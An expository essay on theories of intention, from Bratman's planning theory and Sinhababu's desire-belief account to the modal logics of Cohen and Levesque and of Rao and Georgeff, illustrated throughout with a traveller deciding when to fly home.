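# Attributing intentions to agents: Rao and Georgeff's belief-desire-intention account and how it has been formalised

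## Intention, commitment and the logical tools

An intention is an attitude towards a course of action or an outcome that an agent has settled on and is disposed to carry through. On the belief-desire-intention (BDI) account, agents have intentions as well as beliefs about the world and desires about how it should go, and their beliefs and desires alone don't fully explain what they do. The account comes from the philosophy of action, where Michael Bratman (1987) developed it in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Computer scientists soon adopted it to design software agents. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991) gave it a modal logic, a formal language for stating what an agent believes, wants or intends and working out what follows.

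Suppose a woman at a conference intends to fly home on Sunday evening (the example is Bratman's, with some additions). To attribute this intention to her is to say that she has decided to go, even if by Friday she has done nothing about the journey. Intending to go also differs from wanting to go. She may want to be home on Sunday and want just as much to stay with friends until Tuesday, but she cannot sensibly intend both. Her intention gives grounds for predicting that she will look for a way to the airport, turn down an invitation for Sunday night, and not reconsider whenever somebody suggests staying. Her commitment is this disposition to keep the intention until some condition for dropping it is met. Much of the disagreement in the literature is about what that condition should be.

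### Intending to act and acting intentionally

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists three forms of intention. If a traveller intends on Friday to fly on Sunday, she has an intention for the future. When she packs on Sunday, she acts with the intention of catching her plane, and she also packs intentionally. Philosophers would like one account of all three.

Donald Davidson's early account, from 1963, starts with the action. The traveller's packing is intentional because of its relation to a desire (to be home) and a belief (that packing will help her get there), and the word "intention" does not name any further state of mind. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), calls this sort of view a "glue theory". Davidson later saw that it could not easily accommodate what he called pure intending, in which a person, like the traveller on Friday,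 intends something but has not yet taken any step towards it.

Most philosophers have since treated intention as a state of mind and tried to explain intentional action with it. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe, including Michael Thompson, disagree. They hold that to intend to fly on Sunday is already to be on the way to doing so, if only slightly. Mistakes are a problem for this view. Suppose a traveller means to walk to the bus stop by the shortest route and takes a wrong turning. She can no longer do what she intends, and it is hard to say what her walking is aimed at without mentioning an intention that her movements fail to match.

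Even if intention is a state of mind, an agent can do something intentionally without intending to do exactly that. Bratman's argument for this also applies to the journey home. Suppose the Sunday flights are full, and the traveller tries for a seat on two that leave at the same time, knowing that she can take at most one. If she gets on one, she does so intentionally. On what Bratman calls the Simple View, she must then have intended to take that flight. By symmetry, she must also have intended to take the other, and the two intentions together conflict with what she knows. Bratman concludes that she intended only to try for each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies intention-like states, and one can instead keep the Simple View and allow exceptions to the demand for consistency. If Bratman is right, an observer who sees an agent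 achieve something on purpose cannot immediately conclude that the agent intended exactly that outcome.

### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide what to do at the time. Part of his answer is that deliberation takes time and other resources, so an agent who left every decision to the moment of action would often decide badly. The other part is that intentions help agents coordinate with other people and with their own later plans. For example, a traveller's husband can arrange to meet her plane only if she has decided which flight to take, and she has to plan her own weekend around that flight too. Intentions would still be useful for coordination even if an agent could deliberate instantly and without using any resources.

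Intentions are elements of larger plans, and these plans are partial. On Friday, a traveller's plan might include a flight on Sunday evening but not when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport. Bratman requires an agent's plans to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. He also requires her to fill them in over time with whatever means she believes she must now settle on, and he calls failure to do so means-end incoherence.

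Because of these demands, a prior intention shapes later reasoning. The traveller intends to fly, so she must work out how to reach the airport. She also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine before she weighs its merits. She could take a cab or a bus after seeing the friend, and she chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. Her plans determine the problem she is solving and the options open to her, and her desires and beliefs then settle which option she takes.

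An intention to fly is not itself a further reason for flying, and Bratman gives two arguments for this. A further reason would be too weak, since someone who intends an end and sees that a certain means is necessary is strictly required to intend the means or give up the end. It would also be too strong, because the balance of reasons could then favour a foolish decision merely because the agent had made it.

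Intentions have two more features. First, an intention normally controls conduct when the time comes. If the traveller plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, she at least tries to take one, whereas an ordinary desire would only incline her to. Second, intentions resist reconsideration. Davidson had compared a present intention to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given one's current beliefs, which need not bind the agent once those beliefs turn out wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison is incomplete, and he distinguishes changes of belief by whether they require the agent to reconsider. If the traveller learns that no plane can leave on Sunday, she must reconsider, since she cannot rationally intend what she believes she cannot do. If she learns of a further advantage of the Sunday flight, she has no reason to reconsider. If she hears on Sunday morning of a Monday flight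 at half the price, her case falls between these two.

Suppose she would switch to Monday if she reconsidered. Bratman asks whether the gain would be worth the effort and disruption of reconsidering. She has planned her afternoon around the Sunday flight, and her husband has planned his evening around it, so she would have to reconsider those plans too. If the gain is too small, it can be reasonable for her to fly on Sunday even though she would reasonably have picked Monday if she were choosing for the first time that morning. She will seldom work this out explicitly, because deliberating about whether to deliberate takes effort too. She relies on habits instead, and for Bratman her failure to reconsider is reasonable if those habits can be expected to serve her desires well enough over the long run.

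This justification resembles rule-utilitarianism, which defends a practice by its good results and single acts by appeal to the practice, and it meets the same difficulty. If the reasons for having the habit also apply to each single act, then intentions do supply reasons, and foolish decisions can support themselves. If they don't, Bratman seems to be recommending a habit of acting irrationally because the habit has good results. In 1987 he accepted something close to the second option and tried to soften it. Later he argued that having consistent and coherent plans is also part of governing oneself, which has a value apart from its results. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, among others, doubt that there are any such special requirements on intention. This dispute is about whether agents ought to treat their plans in this way. There is much less doubt that people with limited time make partial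 plans and mostly stick to them, and a designer of artificial agents can borrow this arrangement because it is useful, without settling the dispute.

Bratman gives no exact rule for when to drop an intention, so anyone formalising his account has to supply one. In *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) summarise him as saying that an agent abandons an intention only when it has achieved the intention, believes it impossible to achieve, or has abandoned another intention that this one served. This is stricter than what Bratman wrote, because he plainly allows that the cheap Monday flight might lead a reasonable traveller to change her plan, even though it meets none of the three conditions.

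### The asymmetry thesis

Plans have to be consistent with beliefs. According to Bratman's asymmetry thesis, it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will.

The role of plans explains the prohibition. If the traveller believed that she would not be on the Sunday plane, she could hardly ask her husband to meet it or book a cab to catch it. Mere doubt is less damaging. She may know that she loses track of time with old friends, and so be unsure whether she will make the flight, but she can still intend to make it and may plan more carefully because of her doubt. Schwenkler's *Intention as Belief* cites Bratman's own case of someone who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but does not believe that she will.

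Not everyone accepts the permissive half of the thesis. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler argue that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of one's practical reasoning, that one will do it. On this view, a traveller with no belief about whether she will fly does not intend to fly. Paul Grice's observation that it sounds peculiar to say "I intend to do it, but I might not" lends support to views that tie intention to belief. It does sound peculiar, but there are other ways to explain why. For example, a speaker who announces an intention usually invites others to rely on her, and the second clause partly withdraws that invitation. BDI logics follow Bratman in treating belief and intention as different attitudes, so they need an explicit principle to connect the two.

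### Possible worlds and accessibility

A possible world is a complete way that things might be. An agent's beliefs rule out some worlds, and the remaining worlds are accessible to her by belief. She believes a statement p, written BEL(p), exactly when p is true in every accessible world, and she is uncertain when there is more than one such world. Suppose the traveller is sure that her plane leaves at eight but does not know from which terminal. The plane leaves at eight in all of her accessible worlds, but from the north terminal in some and from the south terminal in others. So she believes that it leaves at eight, but she does not believe that it leaves from the north terminal, nor that it leaves from the south.

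The relation that leads from the agent's present situation to these worlds is called an accessibility relation. Rao and Georgeff give the agent one such relation for belief, another for goals and a third for intentions, and define each attitude in the same way, as truth in all the worlds that the relation picks out. Conditions on a relation correspond to axioms about the attitude. For belief the usual ones are these:

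| Axiom | Formula | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| K | BEL(p → q) → (BEL(p) → BEL(q)) | none; it holds in every such model |
| D | BEL(p) → ¬BEL(¬p) | at least one world is accessible |
| 4 | BEL(p) → BEL(BEL(p)) | whatever is accessible from an accessible world is itself accessible |
| 5 | ¬BEL(p) → BEL(¬BEL(p)) | any two accessible worlds are accessible from each other |

Axiom K makes beliefs closed under implication, and D keeps them consistent. With 4 and 5, the agent also believes that she has the beliefs she has and lacks the ones she lacks. Together these axioms form the system KD45, which does not require beliefs to be true. For example, if the airline has moved the flight to seven and the traveller still believes the old time, the actual world is not among the worlds accessible to her.

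Rao and Georgeff adopt only axioms K and D for goals and intentions. Under D, the traveller cannot intend to fly on Sunday and also intend not to. Under K, if she intends to fly, and intends that if she flies she will take a cab first, then she intends to take the cab. The problem of side effects is whether this conclusion should also follow when she merely believes the conditional instead of intending it.

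Because a logical truth holds in every world, this semantics implies that the agent believes every logical truth, however intricate, and also has each one as a goal and an intention. The traveller, for example, intends that she will either fly on Sunday or not fly on Sunday. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge it and mention a weaker semantics that would relieve it in part but would require giving up K. They keep the standard semantics, which fits poorly with Bratman's starting point of an agent who forms plans because she cannot think everything through.

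### Linear and branching time

Intentions concern the future, so the worlds need to extend in time. In a linear-time logic, each world is a single history, with one past and one future. We can use formulas to state that something is *eventually* true, *always* true, or true *until* something else is. The traveller believes that she will fly home if she eventually does so in every history consistent with her beliefs.

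Let B be the set of histories compatible with the traveller's beliefs and I the set compatible with her intentions. The asymmetry thesis requires the two sets to overlap, but neither has to contain the other. If they share a history, she cannot intend to fly while believing that she will not, because in that history she would both fly and not fly. For her to intend to fly without believing that she will, B must be allowed to contain histories outside I, such as one in which she stays too long with her friend and misses the plane. She may also believe that the cabin will be crowded without intending it, so I must be allowed to contain histories outside B.

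A linear model of time does not show what the agent could have done instead. On Sunday afternoon the traveller can take the cab or the bus, and she does not know whether the buses are running. In a linear model, her choice and her uncertainty both appear as a set of different histories, and nothing marks which differences are up to her. A branching-time logic separates the two. Each world becomes a tree with one past and many futures, which Rao and Georgeff call a time tree, and its branches are the courses of events open from a given moment. Because the traveller is unsure about the buses, she has two accessible trees, one in which the bus gets her to the airport and one in which it never comes. Each tree also has a branch for the cab. Something is *optional* if it is true on at least one path into the future and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. The traveller believes that reaching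 the airport is optional but does not believe that it is inevitable.

Branching time is more expressive, but a tree with no branch marked as the actual future can represent only what can happen and what must happen, not what will. The asymmetry thesis is about what the agent believes she *will* do. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent who intends to reach some state must believe that there is a path to it, but need not believe that she will ever reach it. This rules out intending what one thinks impossible, but Bratman asked for more than that. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff concede that their logic captures only a weak form of the thesis. They credit Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's earlier linear-time logic with modelling some aspects of the thesis faithfully, but find that it leaves some of the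 side-effect problems unsolved.

Theorists have given four main accounts of intention, not all of them in this logic. Cohen and Levesque define it in terms of other attitudes, as a goal that the agent keeps until she believes it is achieved or impossible. Rao and Georgeff treat it as an attitude in its own right, with its own accessible worlds. Designers of planning programs treat it as a stored plan that the program keeps, fills in and uses to limit the further options it considers. The most recent account defines it as a pattern of behaviour that fits a commitment to reaching certain states.

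## Intention defined from beliefs, desires and goals

Some philosophers think beliefs and desires can explain why people make plans and stick to them, so there is no need to treat intention as a third attitude. They usually start from Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), which traces an intentional action to a desire and a belief. In *Intending* (1973), Robert Audi applied the same two attitudes to the future, so that a person intends, roughly, what she wants to do and believes she probably will do. Sinhababu defends this approach more fully in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013).

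### An intention as a suitably placed desire

On Sinhababu's account, an agent intends an outcome if she meets three conditions. She desires the outcome. She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the outcome more likely. If she believed that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would cause her to start behaving that way without further practical reasoning. The intention is the desire itself, and the other two conditions specify how a desire must relate to her beliefs and behaviour to count as an intention.

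A traveller intends to be home on Sunday night. She wants to be home, and she believes that taking a cab at six on Sunday will help her get there. When she sees that it is six, she will get into a cab without deciding anything further. She may also want to stay with her friends until Tuesday, but this desire is too weak to make her stay, so it isn't an intention. Sinhababu calculates the force behind an action by multiplying the strength of the desire by the amount the action raises the probability of satisfying it. Suppose her desire to be home has a strength of 10, and the cab raises her chance of getting there from 0.1 to 0.9. The force behind taking the cab is 8. If her desire to stay has a strength of 7, and giving up her seat on the flight would raise her chance of staying from 0 to 1, the force behind giving it up is 7, so she flies home.

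Sinhababu's second condition requires an agent to believe only that her action makes success more likely, not that she will succeed. A basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line as time runs out intends to score, though he knows that such shots rarely go in. He meets the condition if he believes that shooting makes a basket more likely. This fits the permissive half of Bratman's asymmetry thesis better than Audi's version does.

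Sinhababu explains planning using David Hume's observation that a desire turns our attention to whatever might cause its object or result from it. A traveller who wants to be home starts thinking about cabs and buses. When she finds out that a bus leaves at six, her desire combines with this belief and she intends to catch that bus. Intentions are desires on this account, so they also turn our attention to causes and results, which leads to further planning.

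Persistence is harder to explain, and Sinhababu divides it into two phenomena. First, people seldom reconsider what they intend. He thinks this needs little explanation, since people also seldom reconsider their beliefs until something prompts them. Second, an intention keeps people from forming rival intentions, which he explains by their beliefs about what they will do. In his example, Mike has no wish at eight in the morning to be in the library at noon, but he believes that by noon he will intend to go there and will go. Mike cannot seriously plan to be anywhere else at noon, even though he does not yet intend to go to the library. If a belief about one's own future action is enough to exclude rival plans without an intention, it can also exclude them when someone does have one, as when the traveller turns down dinner on Sunday night because she believes she'll be on a plane.

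The same account explains why people sometimes abandon their intentions. Susie has resolved to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead with her, but she reconsiders and stays when he does. She has learned nothing new, but seeing and hearing him has strengthened her desire for him, while her desire to keep the money he steals from her is as strong as before. Whether an intention lasts depends on how steady its constituent desires are, and Sinhababu says it is unclear how Bratman could explain why some intentions last longer than others. He also rejects Michael Ridge's proposal to add a desire not to deliberate any further, because such a desire would make people watch their own thoughts for signs of deliberation, which they rarely do after making up their minds.

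Bratman objected that even a predominant desire can leave open the question of what to do. Somebody may want above all to go to the library at noon and still be considering a concert. Sinhababu replies that this counts only against identifying intention with desire alone, since a desire paired with a belief about means does control conduct. This reply is only partly convincing. The person who has decided differs from the person still considering the concert in meeting the condition that she would act without further practical reasoning, and Bratman could say that this is much of what he means by having settled the matter. They would then disagree about whether being settled is an attitude of its own or a feature of a desire, which is a smaller disagreement than the title of Sinhababu's paper suggests.

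Bratman's objection has more force when someone intends to do something but doesn't believe she will do it. Suppose the traveller loses track of time so often that she doesn't believe she will set out for the airport, though she intends to. On Bratman's theory, her intention still counts against accepting dinner on Sunday night, but on Sinhababu's, she lacks the belief that would exclude the dinner. Sinhababu could reply that she will be readier to accept the dinner, because he thinks firm beliefs exclude rival options more firmly than weak ones do. Whether she will is partly a question about how people behave, and he argues from imagined cases rather than experiments.

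Sinhababu limits his claim to humans and grants that engineers could build artificial agents whose intentions are not made up of beliefs and desires. A designer can therefore accept his account of human intention and still ask which definition of intention would be most useful in a machine.

### Time lines and realism

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), a shorter version of which appeared in 1987, Cohen and Levesque wanted principles that could serve as specifications for artificial agents and also approximate a theory of human action. They tried to reproduce the roles that Bratman gives to intention, but they defined it from belief, goals, time and action. Meyer and colleagues call this surprising, given that Bratman had argued against any such reduction. Unlike Sinhababu's account, the definition includes a rule for when the agent may drop her goal.

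Creel's (2005) thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out the logic from the beginning. Each possible world is a single time line with one event for every whole number. HAPPENS(a) is true when action a comes next on the line, and DONE(a) is true when a has just finished. A semicolon joins actions in sequence, and a formula followed by a question mark is a test, which takes no time and succeeds only if the formula is true at that point. So HAPPENS(cab; home?) means the traveller is about to take a cab and will then be home. The sign ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always". LATER(p) means that p is false now but eventually true.

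BEL is belief as described in the first section, with the KD45 axioms. GOAL(p) is true when p holds in every time line compatible with what the agent has chosen, and the GOAL operator obeys only K and D. "Goal" is a misleading name, since it covers everything that holds in all the futures the agent has chosen, including parts the agent doesn't care about. Later authors have preferred "choice" or "preference".

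Cohen and Levesque also require every goal world to be a belief world, a condition they call realism, because an agent chooses among the futures she thinks possible. As a result, whatever she believes, she also has as a GOAL. If the traveller is sure that the cabin will be crowded, it is crowded in all her belief worlds. Her goal worlds are a selection from these, so it is crowded in all of them too.

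This is harmless if GOAL(p) only means that p is part of the futures she has chosen, but it sounds wrong if it means that she wants p. Meyer and colleagues describe a weaker condition due to David Sadek, on which the two sets of worlds only have to overlap, as the asymmetry thesis requires. The traveller then no longer has to have a crowded cabin as a GOAL, but some of the futures she has chosen may be ones she believes will not happen. (Rao and Georgeff use the name "strong realism" for a different condition again.)

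### Persistent goals

An achievement goal is something that the agent has as a goal for later and believes to be false now. A persistent goal adds a rule for dropping it. In Creel's notation, leaving out the agent's name, the definition is:

P-GOAL(p) ≡ GOAL(LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER(p)))

The first clause means that p becomes true later in every time line the agent has chosen. The second means that she believes p isn't true yet, so she can't be committed in this sense to keeping things as they are. BEFORE(r, s) means that if s ever becomes true, r becomes true by then. The last clause means that if she ever stops having p as a goal for later, she must by then have come to believe either that p is true or that it never will be.

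Let p be "the traveller is at home and it is Sunday night". On Friday she believes that p is false, and she is home on Sunday night in all the futures she has chosen. When she gets home on Sunday night, she believes p, which releases her from the goal. If a storm on Saturday closes the airport and the roads until Monday, she comes to believe that p will never be true, which also releases her. If p were just "she is at home", with no date, the storm would only delay her and would meet neither condition for release.

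Suppose that on Sunday morning she hears that the Monday flight is half the price. She believes neither that she is home nor that she can't get home, so under the definition she can't drop her intention. Rao and Georgeff call such an agent fanatically committed.

Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow a relativised version, which adds an escape condition to the two beliefs. Meyer and colleagues illustrate it with a student who comes back to his dormitory late without a key and plans to climb the wall. Another student then opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, but he no longer has a reason to, so he drops the plan. Suppose the traveller wants to be home on Sunday only to see her husband, and her escape condition is learning that he will be away.

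| What happens | Fanatical commitment | Relativised commitment |
|---|---|---|
| She arrives home on Sunday night | She may drop the goal, since she believes p | The same |
| A storm closes every route until Monday | She may drop it, since she believes p will never be true | The same |
| Her husband has to go away until Tuesday | She must keep it | She may drop it, by the escape condition |
| She hears of a cheaper flight on Monday | She must keep it | She must keep it, unless the escape condition also mentions fares |

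"Must" is imprecise here, because the last clause of the definition describes the rest of the actual time line and doesn't instruct the agent. If the traveller switches to Monday for the cheaper fare, the clause was already false on Friday, so she never had the persistent goal, however determined she felt. But if she would have accepted the first cheap offer and nobody made her one, she did have the goal. Commitment as a disposition is different, because she can have or lack it on Friday whatever happens later.

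Realism causes a further difficulty. On Friday the traveller believes that the cabin is not crowded yet but will be on Sunday. By realism, she then has the goal that the cabin be crowded later, and because she believes it is not crowded now, this is an achievement goal. If she goes on expecting a crowded cabin until she boards and finds it full, the goal also meets the definition of a persistent goal. A confident prediction can have the same logical form as a commitment, so the definition of intention has to add something to separate them.

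In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh (1991) objects that persistent goals are too hard to give up. His example is Joe, who intends to go to Mars but changes his mind when he realises he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Joe believes neither that he has been to Mars nor that he will never get there. Relativising the goal to his reason doesn't help, because his reason was to appear in the history books as a pioneer, and he still wants that.

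A defender could add the training to Joe's escape condition, but the condition would then have to list everything that might reasonably change his mind. Meyer and colleagues note that a condition this general makes it hard to go beyond specific cases. Singh considers replacing the two beliefs with broader ones, so that Joe may stop when he believes that going on is too expensive. He argues that this reduces to the maxim that an agent should keep an intention as long as it is useful. The maxim is trivially true, and an agent following it would have to check at every moment whether each intention was still useful, which is the work that intentions were supposed to save.

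Singh proposes measuring commitment by the effort an agent is willing to spend. The agent sets the amount when it forms the intention, according to the benefit it expects, and reconsiders only after spending well over that amount or running out of means that are easy and safe enough. Someone committed to being at the airport by six will try several taxis, walk to a better corner or rent a car, but shouldn't hijack a bus. This gives a limited agent a reason to persist without requiring it to pursue every goal until the goal is achieved or becomes impossible. However, the agent must estimate the benefit in advance, and if the estimate is badly wrong, it may persist for a long time before reconsidering.

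### Intending an action and intending a state

A persistent goal is not yet an intention, because the agent need not bring it about herself. The traveller could have a persistent goal that her neighbour sell his house. Cohen and Levesque define intentions as persistent goals to have *done* something, with separate definitions for actions and states. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in a paper also entitled *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give the definition for an action a as:

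INTEND1(a) ≡ P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS(a))?; a))

The agent is committed to having done the action a immediately after believing that she was about to do it. Requiring this belief rules out doing a by accident. If the traveller intends to wake her host and then wakes him by accidentally dropping a suitcase, she hasn't fulfilled her intention, because she did not believe beforehand that she was about to wake him.

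An intention to bring about a state p needs a looser definition, since one can intend to be home without having decided how to get there:

INTEND2(p) ≡ P-GOAL(∃e DONE([BEL(∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; p?)) ∧ ¬GOAL(¬HAPPENS(e; p?))]?; e; p?))

Here the agent is committed to having done some sequence of actions e that ends with p true. Just before starting, she must have believed that she was about to do something (e′) that would bring p about, and she must not have chosen against bringing it about by e. The definition uses both e and e′ because what she does may differ in detail from anything she had in mind. If the traveller falls asleep at her friends' house and they carry her to their car and drive her home, she is home on Sunday night but has not fulfilled her intention to get there. Nor does the definition count filling the cabin as one of her intentions. The cabin may be crowded in every future she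 has chosen, but she isn't committed to having filled it.

### Singh's technical objections

In *A Critical Examination of the Cohen-Levesque Theory of Intentions* (1992), Singh raised three problems with the logic itself, and Creel and colleagues try to answer each of them.

One of Cohen and Levesque's theorems leads from persistence to success. They assume that nobody keeps a goal for the future forever. Suppose the traveller has a persistent goal that her neighbour sell his house. She will drop it at some point, and by the definition of a persistent goal she must by then believe either that he has sold or that he never will. Suppose also that she doesn't come to believe he never will, and that she is never wrong when she believes he has sold. Then she will come to believe correctly that he has sold, even though she has done nothing to bring it about.

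The reasoning is valid, but the premises are flawed. The definition lets an agent drop a persistent goal only if she believes it achieved or impossible, the extra assumption guarantees that she eventually drops it, and the theorem rules out her believing it impossible. Creel and colleagues add a further assumption of "no infinite deferral". If an agent has a persistent goal and won't come to believe it impossible before dropping it, then at some point she intends it in a strong sense, with a plan that she believes she is about to carry out successfully. The sale still follows, but the theory now guarantees that she also tries to bring it about. This removes the absurdity Singh identified, but by stipulation, since the account doesn't explain why a committed agent eventually acts.

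The definition also prevents an agent from intending to do the same thing twice in a row. If the traveller has just rung a doorbell on purpose, she believes that she has just done so. A persistent goal has to be something she believes is false, so she can't yet intend to ring again. Creel and colleagues answer that people intend an action together with an expected result. A lumberjack who swings his axe twice intends the second swing to cut deeper. They add such results to the logic as sets of time lines, and conclude that agents should not intend actions for their own sake. This works for the lumberjack, but it is less clear that somebody who hums a note twice for the pleasure of humming expects a different result the second time.

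The last problem arises when an agent does two things at once. Suppose the traveller intends to pack two bags and make two phone calls, and hasn't decided in what order. She packs a bag, makes a call, packs the other bag and makes the other call. The original definition of intending an action requires her to believe beforehand that the exact sequence she carries out is about to happen. She had no such belief, so under that definition she fulfilled neither intention, although she packed both bags and made both calls.

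In response, Creel and colleagues distinguish weak intentions from strong ones. An agent with a weak intention has a persistent goal to have done something herself, but need not believe anything about how. A strong intention also requires a plan that the agent believes is about to succeed. The traveller can hold both weak intentions while she works out the order. This brings the logic closer to Bratman's partial plans, but the weak definition no longer includes the test that ruled out accidents, so an agent who weakly intends to wake her host now succeeds if she wakes the host by accidentally dropping the suitcase.

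### Later reconstructions

Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin revised Cohen and Levesque's definition of an achievement goal, on which the rest of the account depends. According to Meyer and colleagues, they reason that an agent can drop a goal as achieved only when she believes that she has achieved it. Her goal should therefore be to *believe* p at some later time, and it is enough that she doesn't believe p now. They imagine a general who sends a message and is sure he will never find out whether it arrived. Its arrival can be his achievement goal on Cohen and Levesque's definition, but not on the revised one, because he believes he will never be able to drop it as achieved. The revised definition fits better with how agents drop goals, but it excludes some ordinary intentions. A woman who leaves money in her will for her grandson's education surely intends it to pay for his education,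 even though she knows she will never find out whether it did.

Sadek and Philippe Bretier changed the link between the agent's action and the result, so that her action only has to start something that another person finishes. The traveller can intend to get a ticket by asking her husband to buy one. They also considered a much stronger commitment, under which an agent must choose every action that she believes would achieve her goal. Herzig and Longin objected that somebody who intends to spend a weekend in Paris would then have to steal a car if the trains were on strike.

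None of these changes lets an agent fill in her intentions over time, as Bratman requires. Meyer and colleagues point out that Cohen and Levesque's logic has no account of how an agent who intends to go to Paris comes to intend to go by train, and then to take a taxi to the station.

Emiliano Lorini and Herzig added attempts to the logic, because intentions normally make an agent try, and trying can fail. Their principle is that an agent who attempts a feasible action performs it. To state this, they had to add possible actions to Cohen and Levesque's worlds, which are time lines containing only the actions that actually happen.

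## Rao and Georgeff's logic of intention

Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic does not need Lorini and Herzig's addition, because the branches of its time trees already represent the actions an agent could take. Since intention has its own accessible worlds, the definition of having an intention does not include the rule by which an agent drops one. A designer can therefore combine the same account of intention with different rules for different agents.

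### Time trees and events

A time tree consists of time points, each with a single past and at least one future. Each step from one point to the next is labelled with a primitive event, which is something the agent can do directly. If one step from a point is labelled "bridge" and another "ferry", the agent can choose between them. Longer events connect points further apart. This leaves some room for Bratman's partial plans, because an agent's plan can contain "deliver the parcel" before she has broken it down into loading, crossing the river and unloading.

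The labels also distinguish success from failure. Rao and Georgeff point out that a thief who robs a bank, a thief who tries and fails, and a thief who never tries face three different futures. A failed event also changes the world, and may force the agent to plan again. They write succeeded(e) if the event e has just succeeded, failed(e) if it has just failed, and done(e) in either case. They write does(e) if every path from the present point begins with e, whether e succeeds or fails. The agent chooses what to attempt, but her environment determines whether the attempt succeeds. Within a single tree, an event can succeed in only one way from a given point, so an agent who doesn't know what a success would lead to has to consider several trees.

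The operators *optional* and *inevitable* combine with temporal operators such as ◇ ("eventually"). The formula optional(◇p) means that p eventually holds on at least one path from the present point, and inevitable(◇p) means that p eventually holds on every such path. The formula inevitable(ψ) is defined as ¬optional(¬ψ).

### Belief, goal and intention worlds

A world w together with a time t is called a situation. For each situation, the relation B picks out the worlds the agent believes possible, G the worlds that represent her goals, and I the worlds that represent her intentions. The truth conditions for the three attitudes have the same form:

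- BEL(φ) is true in w at t if and only if φ is true at t in every world in B(w, t).
- GOAL(φ) is true in w at t if and only if φ is true at t in every world in G(w, t).
- INTEND(φ) is true in w at t if and only if φ is true at t in every world in I(w, t).

The relations depend on the time as well as the world, so an agent can change her mind as she moves along a path. These conditions don't connect the three attitudes, so without further restrictions an agent could intend to cross a bridge that she believes no longer exists.

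Rao and Georgeff make the connection with sub-worlds. A sub-world of a time tree is what remains after one removes some of its branches and changes nothing else. At every point that remains, the same facts hold and the agent has the same attitudes as before, and the same events connect the points. The sign ⊑ stands for "is a sub-world of". Strong realism then consists of two conditions:

- For every belief world there is a goal world that is a sub-world of it: ∀w′ ∈ B(w, t) ∃w″ ∈ G(w, t) such that w″ ⊑ w′.
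- For every goal world there is an intention world that is a sub-world of it: ∀w′ ∈ G(w, t) ∃w″ ∈ I(w, t) such that w″ ⊑ w′.

Each belief world is a tree of possible futures and represents one way things might be. If that world were the actual one, its goal sub-world would contain the futures the agent wants, and its intention sub-world would contain those she has committed herself to. She can discard branches of a tree by forming goals and intentions, but she can't choose which tree she is in.

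These conditions allow goal or intention worlds that match no belief world, and Rao and Georgeff use this to keep foreseen side effects out of an agent's intentions.

### The eight axioms

Rao and Georgeff add eight axioms to the standard ones for each attitude. These eight connect the attitudes with one another and with action. In the first two, α stands for an O-formula, their term for a formula in which "inevitable" has no positive occurrence outside the scope of BEL, GOAL and INTEND. In practice, O-formulas are mostly statements about present facts and about which options exist.

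| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| AI1 | GOAL(α) → BEL(α) | If she has an option as a goal, she believes that she has the option |
| AI2 | INTEND(α) → GOAL(α) | If she intends an option, she has it as a goal |
| AI3 | INTEND(does(e)) → does(e) | If she intends to do a primitive action next, she does it |
| AI4 | INTEND(φ) → BEL(INTEND(φ)) | She believes that she has the intentions she has |
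| AI5 | GOAL(φ) → BEL(GOAL(φ)) | She believes that she has the goals she has |
| AI6 | INTEND(φ) → GOAL(INTEND(φ)) | If she intends something, intending it is one of her goals |
| AI7 | done(e) → BEL(done(e)) | She notices every primitive event that occurs |
| AI8 | INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ) | She gives up every intention sooner or later |

AI1 and AI2 follow from strong realism. If every goal world has a path on which p comes about, then every belief world has one too, because each belief world contains all the paths of some goal world. The axioms are restricted to O-formulas because removing branches from a world never adds an option but can make an avoidable outcome inevitable. For example, if an agent discards every branch on which she fails, success is inevitable in her goal worlds, even though she may know that she could fail.

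Suppose now that an agent intends p to come about inevitably, INTEND(inevitable ◇p). Every time tree has at least one path, so whatever is inevitable is also optional. This is a logical truth, and her intentions are closed under logical consequence, so INTEND(optional ◇p). By AI2 she has this option as a goal, GOAL(optional ◇p), and by AI1 she believes that she has it, BEL(optional ◇p). In one line:

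INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → BEL(optional ◇p)

A present-tense statement is also an O-formula, and sub-worlds keep the facts of the original tree. An agent who intends p to be true now therefore already believes p, so an intention to change something must include a temporal operator such as ◇.

AI3 requires an agent to try to do what she intends, but whether she succeeds depends on the environment. Meyer and colleagues find it rather strict, since an agent might reasonably postpone what she intends, and they note that it doesn't cover complex actions. The definition of does(e) makes AI3 stricter still. If she intends to do e next, every path from her actual situation must begin with e. So as long as two actions are really open to her, she can't intend either as her next action.

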